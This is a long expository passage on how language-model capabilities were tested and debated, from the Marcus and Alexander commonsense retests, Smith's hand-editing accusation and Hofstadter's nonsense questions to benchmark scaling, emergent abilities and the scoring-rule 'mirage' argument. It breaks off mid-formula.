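In *My Bet* (June 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described a recurring cycle. A critic, usually Marcus, lists simple tasks that a new model fails. A year or two later a bigger model can do them, and critics find slightly harder ones. To support this, Alexander took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in an earlier article by Marcus and gave them to the latest version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are graded. For example, when a prompt described someone drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle, GPT-2 predicted that they would get sick of it fast, while the newer model predicted that they would probably die.

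Alexander then tried the six failures printed in *MIT Technology Review* on the newer model, which scored 4.5 out of 6. It got four right, including the cranberry juice and the dining table. He gave it half a point for the lawyer, because its continuation described a bathing suit as inappropriate but suggested that the court might be lenient. It got no points for a story in which Penny advises Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one, which it continued with "He will like a bottom."

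Alexander's bet was about image generators, such as OpenAI's DALL-E, rather than language models. He had predicted that image generators would soon stop making such mistakes, and a reader called Vitor bet against him. The retests were Alexander's reason for expecting larger models to fix these errors. But they are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the latest models on the service also had instruction tuning.

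Davis and Marcus (2022) pointed out in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that the choice of prompts was also a problem. Alexander retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Even a model that had not changed could seem to improve. Suppose a model answers each prompt correctly half the time, at random. If someone reruns six of its failures, it will get at least four right about one time in three.

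Davis and Marcus reran 80 prompts, nearly the whole collection, on text-davinci-002 at a temperature of 0.7. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed continuations. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, which could easily be chance with so few prompts. They agreed that the newer model was less likely to produce bizarre answers or wander off the subject, but found that it did worse on some prompts. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020, but text-davinci-002 answered five in 2022.

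The model tested in 2022 also did worse on a prompt that had produced what Marcus and Davis called one of GPT-3's more impressive successes. In the prompt, a hotel keeper gives a traveller directions to a bridge and mentions that Gloucester, which has a huge Masonic lodge, is too far. Later the traveller, lost in thought, looks up and sees a Masonic lodge. In both 2020 runs, the traveller then realised the mistake. In 2022, the model placed the traveller in Gloucester but then recommended continuing north, away from the bridge.

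Overall counts can hide changes in either direction. For example, the newer model had one fewer success on the cranberry story but arguably improved on it.

| Added to the cranberry juice | GPT-3 in 2020, at temperature 0 | text-davinci-002 in 2022, at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | In hospital (success) | Tastes the bleach and spits it out (success) |
| Suntan lotion | In hospital (success) | No effect, barring an allergy (failure) |
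| Lubricant | In hospital (success) | Gags and spits it out (success) |
| Grape juice | Dead (failure) | Not great, but probably fine (flawed) |

Unlike the 2020 continuations, the 2022 ones correctly distinguish bleach from grape juice. This is only a hint, because each cell has one run and the temperatures differ. But it is a better hint about understanding than the number of successes, because it depends on how the output changes when one ingredient changes.

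Another weakness of the verdicts is that Davis and Marcus marked the outputs themselves during a public argument about them. They also marked strictly. One continuation of the soup story sensibly had the diner ask the waiter for a spoon, but they counted it as a failure because it also suggested asking for a fork if there were no spoons. The comparison between years would have been more convincing if the markers had not known which model produced each output.

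### The argument between Marcus and Alexander

In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus accepted part of Alexander's case, writing that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he thought the important question was whether newer models kept failing in the same general ways, not whether they still failed on the exact strings he and Davis had tried. In his view, the newer models were trained on more text and matched patterns better, but still lacked any model of the physical and psychological world. He also noted that he and Davis had relied on borrowed access and about 150 runs, which could give them no more than a good hunch.

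Marcus offered Alexander a bet of his own, that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if given unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. The bet would have shown little about how often GPT-4 fails unless its terms included the number of attempts, since two determined testers can find many failures in a day whether a model goes wrong half the time or one time in fifty.

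Alexander proposed comparing the models with people instead. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, a gap of one and a half questions out of 15. He argued that five-year-olds have the same parts of the brain as adults, so ridiculous mistakes do not prove that a system lacks the machinery for modelling the world, because it may have a weaker form of the same machinery.

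Alexander's comparison of GPT-3 with a child is a fair reply to the claim that a silly answer proves a mechanism is missing. It is not evidence that GPT-3 had the mechanism, because a child and a language model can get similar scores for different reasons, and one child is a poor sample. Alexander himself thought there was a close to even chance that simple scaling could lead to human-like reasoning.

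In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, Marcus answered that he had never claimed the failures were proof, only "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should consider other approaches. He then accepted two of Alexander's proposed bets, both about whether human-level AI would need new methods. Marcus thought it 80% likely that such a system would explicitly manipulate symbols, and Alexander thought it 34% likely. The argument was now about how to build future systems, and the cranberry juice example had little bearing on it.

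In March 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post. Some commenters suspected that the well-known prompts had been in its training data. One of them reworded a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the web pages containing the prompts mostly gave the wrong answers, so memorising them would not obviously help. Marcus complained that OpenAI had revealed nothing about how it trained GPT-4, so outsiders could not explain its successes or predict its failures.

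The cycle Alexander described was still running in 2025. Marcus reported that ChatGPT had left states out of a table of all 50 US states. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* reported that o1, a newer OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, listed them all when given the same request. Marcus had used the free version, GPT-4o, so his result was accurate for that product but a poor guide to what the best available model could do.

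### Gary Smith and the overnight corrections

A few months before Alexander's retest, a change in GPT-3's answers led to an accusation of cheating. In January 2022, the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. The answers contradicted one another, and one included a question about whether he had a TV. On 18 March he asked twice more and both times got the same sensible answer, that it was not safe. He also tried the dinner-party prompt from Marcus and Davis, and GPT-3's new solution was to serve the dinner in the dining room.

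Smith looked for an explanation and found OpenAI's statement that about 40 contractors had labelled data for InstructGPT. He concluded that these people were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand, and predicted that they would soon fix some other bad answers he had just received. The next day, several of those answers had improved. When first asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 had answered that there was no definitive answer, but now it recommended the match. When Smith changed the options to a box or a match, GPT-3 gave the evasive answer again. He took this as a sign that people had written replies to particular questions by hand.

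An OpenAI spokesperson denied the accusation, telling a reporter that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". The contractors had produced training data. Smith then said he had been mistaken, and a blog that had repeated the accusation changed its headline.

The improvement since January may have come from a new model. OpenAI introduced its instruction-tuned models in early 2022, and users could easily end up on a different model from the one they had tested before. Random sampling could explain the overnight changes. Another user ran the campfire question several times in a row and got mixed answers. Some were the match, and one was that either a match or a bat would work.

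But sampling alone may not fully explain the changes. If GPT-3 gave a sensible answer half the time, a bad answer on one day and a good one on the next would occur by chance for one question in four. Smith published five questions whose answers went from bad to good. If these were the only ones he asked on both days, the chance of all five improving would be about one in a thousand. If he asked many more and published the ones that changed, five would be unremarkable. OpenAI might also have altered the model or its default settings between the two days. The published record doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

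Smith could have avoided the problem by running each question perhaps 20 times on each day, recording the exact model and settings, and comparing success rates instead of single, randomly sampled answers. The same applies to retests that favour the models. One correct answer from a newer GPT-3 was no better evidence of a lasting improvement than Smith's examples were of human editing.

### Nonsense questions and the instruction that changed the answers

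Hofstadter described a different sort of failure in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in *The Economist* in June 2022. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. When asked when Egypt was transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge, it gave the date 13 October 2017. It gave the record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes.

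Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He argued that people mistake retrieval for thought because most of them ask questions whose answers are in the training text. He thought that questions that stretch concepts until they no longer make sense would expose the difference. His question about walking across the English Channel was less absurd than he intended, since a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in 2015.

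The obvious reply was that nobody had told GPT-3 it could reject a question. In ordinary text, an answer usually follows a question. If Hofstadter and Bender asked everything in one session, each answer that took a question at face value also became part of the prompt for the next question and made another such answer more likely.

One user tested text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, by telling it to answer "yo be real" to nonsense questions and to answer other questions normally. The user tossed a coin before each question to choose between sensible and nonsense, ran the test only once, and published that run. The model reliably distinguished the two kinds of question.

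Sejnowski ran a similar comparison. When his prompt introduced GPT-3 as a highly intelligent question-answering bot, GPT-3 gave a time for walking across the English Channel and a year for moving the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt. After he added a sentence saying that the bot replied "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, GPT-3 answered both questions that way. He concluded that GPT-3 was not clueless if properly prepared.

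These results rule out the idea that GPT-3 could only ever play along. But the added instruction might have created much of the performance it seemed to uncover. A commenter on the coin-toss test explained why with some illustrative numbers, using the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

odds after reading the question = odds before × strength of the evidence

Here, the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely such wording is in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. Suppose that only one question in 10,000 in ordinary text is nonsense. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense (odds of 4 to 1), a reader needs evidence with a strength of about 40,000. A prompt that warns that some questions are nonsense might raise the starting estimate to one in three (odds of 1 to 2), in which case a strength of 8 is enough.

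Crude cues could supply a factor of 8. For example, one of Hofstadter's questions was why President Obama does not have a prime number of friends, and "Obama" and "prime number" rarely occur together in sensible text. Without the instruction, GPT-3 would have needed to understand the question much better. On this view, adding the instruction to Hofstadter's version makes it a different, easier test.

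Still, the instruction doesn't indicate which questions are nonsense. If GPT-3 could not distinguish nonsense from sensible questions at all, it would have rejected both equally often. A fair test therefore has to count both the nonsense a model rejects and the sensible questions it wrongly rejects. It also has to include sensible questions with obscure answers, because otherwise a model could score well by rejecting every question it cannot answer.

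Another user tried such questions with the "yo be real" prompt, and GPT-3 labeled two sensible ones as nonsense: who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, and how big the house was where the political writer Lysander Spooner grew up. When someone else reran the list and kept the most probable of 20 continuations, GPT-3 gave a much better answer about the house, that there was no record of its size, but it also gave names for Harding's great-grandparents that appear to be wrong. Adding "don't know" as a third permitted answer helped in one run, but in the next GPT-3 labeled the Harding question as nonsense again.

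In a similar case, Sejnowski asked GPT-3 for explanations. It gave a reasonable account of why nobody can count the angels on a pin, but it also called "How tall is an ant?" nonsense because ants vary in size. His prompt may partly explain this answer, because this time he had told the bot to call any question with "no clear answer" nonsense.

*Some more GPT-3 Experiments* contains a clearer example of GPT-3 wrongly objecting to a sensible question. Davis told GPT-3 to answer logically and to point out illogical questions. He then said he was having trouble growing delphiniums and asked for advice. GPT-3 called the question illogical, apparently confusing who needed advice with who was giving it.

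The instruction therefore established that some questions might be nonsense and provided wording for rejecting them, but the model sorted the questions itself, though imperfectly. These small tests don't show how much the sorting depended on whether a question made sense rather than whether it looked unfamiliar.

Hofstadter's criticism still has some force, because people who ask a question with a false premise seldom know to add a warning. But when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a user reported that it handled Hofstadter's questions without any special prompt. Hofstadter later changed his mind about such systems.

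### From a failure to an inability

Marcus and Davis had anticipated the argument about prompts. They found that GPT-3 got the cranberry question right if the prompt first explained that some mixtures were dangerous and then offered a choice between "dangerous" and "safe". They objected that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. This is a decisive objection to relying on the model, but it doesn't settle what the model has learned, since a person may also fail a badly worded question and pass a clear one.

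The multiple-choice result is not strong evidence of knowledge either, because a guess would be right half the time. A useful check would be to put bleach into the same prompt and see whether the answer changes.

Davis's own tests show how much wording can matter. He told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step". GPT-3 answered nine months, the time needed for a new cow to be born. When he asked instead whether the cow, now called Bess, would ever be alive again, GPT-3 answered that she never would. In its first answer, GPT-3 accepted the question's assumption that the cow would live again, as it did with the assumptions in Hofstadter's questions. The second answer shows that the error didn't come from a missing fact about death.

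Marcus and Davis were careful not to infer too much from a single answer when GPT-3 succeeded. One prompt described a photograph of several artists, among them Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. GPT-3 responded that the photograph was a fake. They warned against assuming that it had compared the two dates, and suggested systematic tests with a range of similar problems. The same caution should apply to single failures, but they were less consistent about applying it there. One response in which someone dies from drinking grape juice can show that GPT-3 was unreliable, but not that it had, as they put it, "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world.

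A group of related failures that persists under different conditions is much stronger evidence. One such group in the collection comes from four prompts about an astronaut on the Moon looking towards the Earth during an eclipse. She would see the Moon's shadow crossing the Earth if she were on the near side during a solar eclipse, but she could not see the Earth at all from the far side. GPT-3 failed all eight runs in 2020, and text-davinci-002 failed all four in 2022. Davis then reworded the four prompts as questions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and got four more wrong answers.

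If each run had independently had even a 20% chance of success, all 16 would have failed only about 3% of the time. The runs were not fully independent, because they reused the same four scenes, and the prompts were those left after the AI Dungeon screening. Still, neither an unlucky sample nor one awkward phrase easily explains the pattern, which suggests that these models could not work out who sees what during an eclipse. This may not set them apart from people, since the geometry is difficult and many adults might get it wrong too.

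## Benchmark scores as models grew: translation, arithmetic and sudden gains

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring rule. Unlike published jokes and collected failures, it gives a success rate, and researchers can use it to compare models of several sizes on the same questions. Scores on some benchmarks rose steadily as models grew, but on others the small models did no better than guessing and the largest did far better. In 2022, Wei and colleagues gathered examples of this abrupt pattern and called them emergent abilities.

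### Translation

Early translation scores were low. Given a prompt of English sentences paired with their French translations, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU on a standard English-to-French test. Radford and colleagues noted that this was slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French to English. This beat several earlier unsupervised systems, which learn from text in each language without translated pairs, but the best such system scored 33.5. Unsupervised systems typically trained on about 500 times as much French text as GPT-2.

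Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on translation to and from English for French, German and Romanian. They gave the model a request to translate a sentence with no examples, or first showed it one or 64 examples in GPT-2's layout of a sentence, an equals sign and a translation. The table compares GPT-3's BLEU scores with the best results they could find for other systems. Supervised systems learn from large numbers of translated pairs.

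| Direction | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, 1 example | GPT-3, 64 examples | Best unsupervised | Best supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 45.6 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| English to German | 24.6 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 41.2 |
| German to English | 27.2 | 30.4 | 40.6 | 35.2 | 40.2 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
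| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.1 | 39.9 |

With 64 examples, GPT-3 beat the unsupervised systems at translating from all three languages into English, but not at translating from English into any of them. Brown and colleagues attributed this to GPT-3's strength as a model of English. A model translating into English has to understand the foreign sentence, but it writes in the language it knows best. English to Romanian was the weakest direction, possibly because GPT-3 reused GPT-2's token vocabulary, which OpenAI had built from almost entirely English text.

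Adding one example translation to the prompt nearly doubled GPT-3's Romanian-to-English score, from 19.9 to 38.6. One pair of sentences cannot teach a model Romanian, so GPT-3 must already have learned most of what it needed. The example probably showed it what kind of output to produce. A zero-shot score can therefore badly underestimate what a model has learned.

GPT-3 also scored higher than the best supervised results in the table for translation from French and German into English. Brown and colleagues did not think they had set a record, because they did not know the translation literature well and suspected that few researchers were competing on these two tests. The table gives some support for that suspicion, since the supervised French-to-English result dated from 2014 and was about 10 points lower than the English-to-French one from 2018.

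GPT-3 translated much better than GPT-2, partly because it was larger and partly because its training data contained far more non-English text. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, slightly smaller than GPT-2, scored 29.2 BLEU from Romanian to English with 64 examples, while GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French to English. The comparison is loose because the languages differ, but it suggests that the added non-English text accounted for much of the gain.

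Comparing the eight sizes of GPT-3 avoids this problem because all eight trained on the same mixture of text. With 64 examples in the prompt, the Romanian-to-English score rises with each increase in model size. With no examples, the score stays at about 3 or below up to 1.3 billion parameters. It then reaches 16.3 at 2.7 billion, falls to 8.3 at 6.7 billion and is about 20 for the two largest models. Brown and colleagues described a smooth trend both with and without examples, but their detailed results support this only for prompts with examples.

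### Arithmetic and scrambled words

Arithmetic scores rose much more steeply. Brown and colleagues wrote ten tests, each with 2,000 random problems such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers as correct. With 50 worked problems in the prompt, the full GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit, about 25% on four-digit and under 10% on five-digit. It got 94.2% on three-digit subtraction and 29.2% on two-digit multiplication.

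The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit addition and subtraction problems and under 10% of every other type. On three-digit addition, the three largest models scored 0.9%, 8.4% and about 80%, from smallest to largest.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether the models could restore distorted words. In one test, they inserted a random punctuation mark or space between every two letters, turning "succession" into "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". In another, they moved letters from one end of the word to the other, turning "inevitably" into "lyinevitab". These tasks are hard for a language model because a token often covers several letters, and the model has to work out the spelling inside it. The table shows few-shot results for all eight sizes of GPT-3. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is in BLEU.

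| Parameters | Romanian to English | Two-digit addition | Removing inserted symbols | Restoring moved letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 350 million | 20.7 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| 760 million | 25.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 10.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 29.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 14.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 33.1 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 34.8 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 21.9 |
| 13 billion | 37.0 | 55.5 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
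| 175 billion | 39.5 | 100.0 | 67.2 | 37.9 |

GPT-3 did not become capable at all tasks at a single size. Across its eight models, translation improved sharply among the smallest and then slowly, addition improved sharply near the largest, and putting a word's moved letters back in order improved gradually throughout. Every model scored below 0.5% on spelling reversed words forwards.

The jump in two-digit addition scores between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters is hard to attribute to a wide gap between the model sizes tested, because the larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one. Guessing doesn't explain it either, since a program that always answered 99, the most common sum, would be right only 1% of the time. However, OpenAI trained only one model of each size, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs of the same model.

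The model size at which the jump appears also depends on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% on two-digit addition with one worked problem in the prompt, but only 55.5% with 50. More examples generally helped the full GPT-3, but even with none it scored 76.9%, higher than any smaller model scored with 50.

When the full GPT-3 got arithmetic problems wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation and not just recalling answers. The errors fit that explanation, but a model could also make them by combining remembered sums of single digits, which is arguably how children add too.

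### Analogies and news articles

Brown and colleagues also collected 374 analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam that dropped this type of question in 2005. One asks which of five pairs of words has the same relationship as "audacious" and "boldness", and the answer is "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy". GPT-3 scored 65.2% when its prompt included several solved examples, 59.1% with one and 53.7% with none. College applicants averaged 57%, and random guessing would score 20%.

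Whether GPT-3 beat the applicants therefore depends on the number of examples. Brown and colleagues considered one-shot or zero-shot tests the fairest comparison with people, and the applicants' average lies between GPT-3's scores on those two tests. With only 374 questions, each score has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so GPT-3 was roughly level with the average applicant. That was still remarkable for a program that nobody had trained on analogies. The smallest GPT-3 model already scored 35.6% with no examples, so this ability did not appear suddenly.

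Another test measured whether people could recognise machine-written news. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the website Newser and had models write matching articles of about 200 words. Each prompt included three earlier news articles to show the format. About 80 Americans per model then rated a mix of real and generated articles on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine".

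Excluding "I don't know" answers, people's accuracy at telling whether a model or a person had written an article was 76% for the smallest model and 52% for the full GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. The decline was uneven, since articles from the 760-million-parameter model were easier to detect than those from the 350-million one. Accuracy was 86% for articles from a deliberately bad model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with articles of about 500 words, accuracy for the full GPT-3 was again 52%.

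GPT-3's most convincing article described a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% of judgments about whether a person or the model wrote it were correct. The easiest to detect was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo, and in it the television host Megyn Kelly repeatedly tells Phoenix that he can change his mind. The test measures whether an article reads like news, not whether it is true. GPT-3 was given only a headline and subtitle, so it had to make up the details.

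### Turning curves into thresholds

Wei and colleagues plotted results like these for several families of models. Each point on a graph is one model, with its training compute on the horizontal axis and its test score on the vertical axis. They looked for curves that fitted their definition of emergence, with scores near chance at first and then well above it. Plotting the number of parameters instead of compute gave curves of similar shape, because developers had usually increased both together.

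The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples of compute. This suits models that differ by factors of thousands, but it affects how sudden a rise looks. On a linear scale, the seven smaller GPT-3 models would all sit in the leftmost 7% of the graph, and a rise that happened only in the full GPT-3 would appear as a long sloping line.

Many of the examples come from two large collections of tests. Many researchers contributed to BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 tasks, including unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and naming films from emoji. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the other collection, usually called MMLU, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, such as law, history, physics and medicine, at levels from elementary school to professional exams.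 Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

Untrained online workers scored 34.5% on MMLU. Specialists do much better in their own fields. The MMLU paper estimates that a test-taker at the 95th percentile of the US medical licensing exam would score about 87% on the medical questions. The full GPT-3 averaged 43.9% (Synced, 2020), about the score expected from answering a quarter of the questions correctly and guessing on the rest.

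The table lists some of the thresholds that Wei and colleagues reported. Each is the smallest model in which they considered the ability present.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems with chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
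| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, on avoiding common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, on the meanings of words | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The entry for three-digit arithmetic depends on what counts as having the ability. At 13 billion parameters, GPT-3 solved about 8% of three-digit additions. That is far above chance, since always giving the most common sum would be right about once in a thousand tries, but few people would say it amounts to being able to add. If the ability means getting most answers right, the threshold is somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

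Wei and colleagues acknowledged that "near-random" was open to interpretation. Two of them examined the curves for the BIG-Bench tasks and called a task emergent only if both agreed. Of the 210 tasks, they classified 67 (about a third) as emergent, 58 as rising smoothly and 45 as flat, meaning that no model did better than chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these categories, for example because the scores were too noisy or did not depend on model size.

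Researchers could not find a clear pattern in which tasks were emergent. Tasks about analogies and social reasoning were emergent relatively often, but logical reasoning tasks were not especially so. The proportion of arithmetic tasks that were emergent was also low, even though some of the first known examples of emergence were in arithmetic.

### The count of 137

Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models* gave a longer list, and people often cited its total to indicate how widespread emergence was. The list consists of 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, seven tasks from individual papers and 12 techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, that helped only larger models.

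Many of these 137 results are related. The 51 MMLU subjects are parts of one test with one format, and 44 of them come from a single comparison between two Chinchilla models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger model scored well above chance in international law, astronomy, marketing and dozens of other subjects. One could equally describe these results as a single finding that the larger model knew much more than the smaller one.

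Wei credited the smaller Chinchilla with the other seven subjects, including anatomy and high school statistics. Chance might explain some of these. If a model guessed every answer in 57 subjects with 100 questions each, it would probably score above 30% in about six of them. The post's criterion is a score "well-above random", but it gives no cut-off, so it is hard to tell how many of the seven reflect more than chance.

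The choice of test version matters too. BIG-Bench includes several tests of arithmetic and elementary maths, and Wei and colleagues classified them very differently.

| BIG-Bench test | Pattern as models grew |
|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | Rises smoothly |
| Arithmetic | Emerges at about 1 billion parameters |
| Modified arithmetic | Emerges at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and 68 billion in LaMDA |
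| Elementary maths questions | Emerges at 540 billion parameters, in PaLM |
| Multistep arithmetic | No model above chance |

The thresholds differ, presumably because harder problems need better models, so "arithmetic emerges at 13 billion parameters" is incomplete without the name of the test and the model family. Results for other abilities also depend on the test. The table of thresholds lists TruthfulQA as emergent in Gopher, but on BIG-Bench's version, models scored above chance and their scores were unrelated to their size. Models' ability to restore moved letters improved gradually in Brown and colleagues' tests, which put 100 examples in the prompt, but no model did better than chance on a BIG-Bench task called "cycled letters".

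### The Word in Context test

Word in Context (WiC) is the most instructive case because researchers publicly guessed why a model was failing, and a later model's results tested that guess. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so random guessing scores 50%. In one question, the word is "outfitter". In the first sentence, an outfitter provides everything for a safari, and in the second, someone goes to a specialist outfitter to buy boots. The expected answer is no, though many people might say yes.

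On Word-in-Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples in the prompt, about the same as guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task, but none produced a strong score. Model size did not seem to be the obstacle, since BERT-Large, with about 300 million parameters, scored 69.6% after fine-tuning on the task. GPT-3 was also weak at other comparisons of two pieces of text, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

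Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's architecture might be the cause. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its representation of a word can draw only on what came before. When it processes the first sentence of a WiC question, it has no information about the second. BERT is bidirectional, so it can use the text on both sides of a word. Brown and colleagues proposed building a bidirectional model as large as GPT-3.

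With no examples in the prompt, the GPT-3 models scored 0% on WiC, which also suggests a problem with the test set-up. Random guessing would get about half the answers right, and a model would have to know the right answers to avoid them all. More likely, the scoring did not count the models' outputs as valid answers. The few-shot score of 49.4% does not have this problem, but the zero-shot result shows that a flat line on a graph can reflect the format of a test instead of a missing ability.

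Google then trained PaLM, which also processes text from left to right. Wei and colleagues reported that performance on WiC jumped between the 62-billion- and 540-billion-parameter versions, and that the larger one scored clearly above chance. Google had trained both on 780 billion tokens, so the amount of training text does not explain the jump. The change that Brown and colleagues had proposed was therefore not needed to score above chance.

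PaLM's result shows that a left-to-right model can do the task, but not that architecture was irrelevant. BERT-Large had reached 69.6% with less than a thousandth of PaLM's parameters, though with fine-tuning, and a large bidirectional model might have succeeded with much less compute than PaLM needed. PaLM also used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3 and different data, so the result does not establish that a larger GPT-3 would have succeeded at the same scale.

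The WiC results showed that it is risky to treat a flat curve as a limit when predicting progress. In early 2022, GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored at chance on WiC at every size, and an observer might reasonably have concluded that larger models would do no better. But it would be just as risky to assume that a flat curve will eventually rise. Wei and colleagues listed 45 BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest models were still at chance, and called them candidates for future emergence. The curves did not indicate which of them would improve next.

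### Why the thresholds are hard to locate

A jump in scores between two models shows only that the change occurred somewhere between them, and the gaps in training compute were often wide. The full GPT-3 took about 14 times as much compute to train as the next largest version. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, the largest Gopher model took 43 times as much as the next largest, and the largest Chinchilla model took 66 times as much. With no models in between, MMLU scores could have risen either abruptly or steadily across those gaps.

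LaMDA came in 13 sizes, which narrows the gaps between model sizes, but Google did not train them all on the same amount of text. It trained the version with 8.6 billion parameters on 132 billion tokens, the one with about 69 billion on 292 billion tokens and the largest on 674 billion. An improvement near the top of the range could therefore come from more parameters, more text or both. Training compute combines the two into one number, so it cannot separate their effects.

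Comparisons between model families are harder still, because their training data also differed in content. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, although both had more parameters and used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM might have benefited from better data, including more computer code and more languages than LaMDA had, or from processing numbers one digit at a time. They could not test these explanations separately because training so many large models would have cost too much.

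Extra training can also lower the model size at which an ability appears. The MMLU leaderboard kept by Hendrycks and colleagues lists a fine-tuned 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 at 43.2%, almost the same as the full GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Flan-T5-Large, an instruction-tuned Google model with under a billion parameters, scored 41.9%. These results do not contradict Wei and colleagues' claim, which concerned models given only a few examples in the prompt, but they rule out the stronger claim that a model needs tens of billions of parameters to answer such questions.

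Wei and colleagues did not treat the thresholds as fixed. They also recognised that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement, but they did not think it fully explained the jumps.

Small models have since passed the old thresholds easily. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025 with 4 billion parameters, scored about 73% on MMLU in the company's tests, compared with 43.9% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3, so by the usual approximation its training took more than twice as much compute. The result therefore shows that the MMLU threshold fell sharply in parameters, but not that it fell in compute.

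## Scoring the same answers differently: is the sudden gain real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of scoring rule probably created the sudden gains on those graphs. In their account, the models' answers improved steadily as the models grew, but strict scoring rules made the improvement look sudden, so a jump in the score would not show a sudden change in the model.

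### How steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose the answer to a problem is five tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p. If errors on different tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵, which is the model's expected exact-match score. The expected number of wrong tokens is 5(1 − p). This is roughly the expected token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer.

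| Chance that each token is right | Whole answer right (exact match) | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

Each row adds 20 percentage points to the chance of getting a token right. The number of wrong tokens falls by exactly one per row, but exact match rises by about 3 points, then 14, then 42. Plotting the number of wrong tokens therefore gives a straight line, while plotting exact match for the same answers gives a curve that stays near zero and then rises sharply. Longer answers make the curve steeper. A model that gets 90% of tokens right gets 59% of five-token answers entirely right, but only 12% of twenty-token ones.

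To bring in model size, Schaeffer and his co-authors used the observation that cross-entropy loss tends to fall as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative

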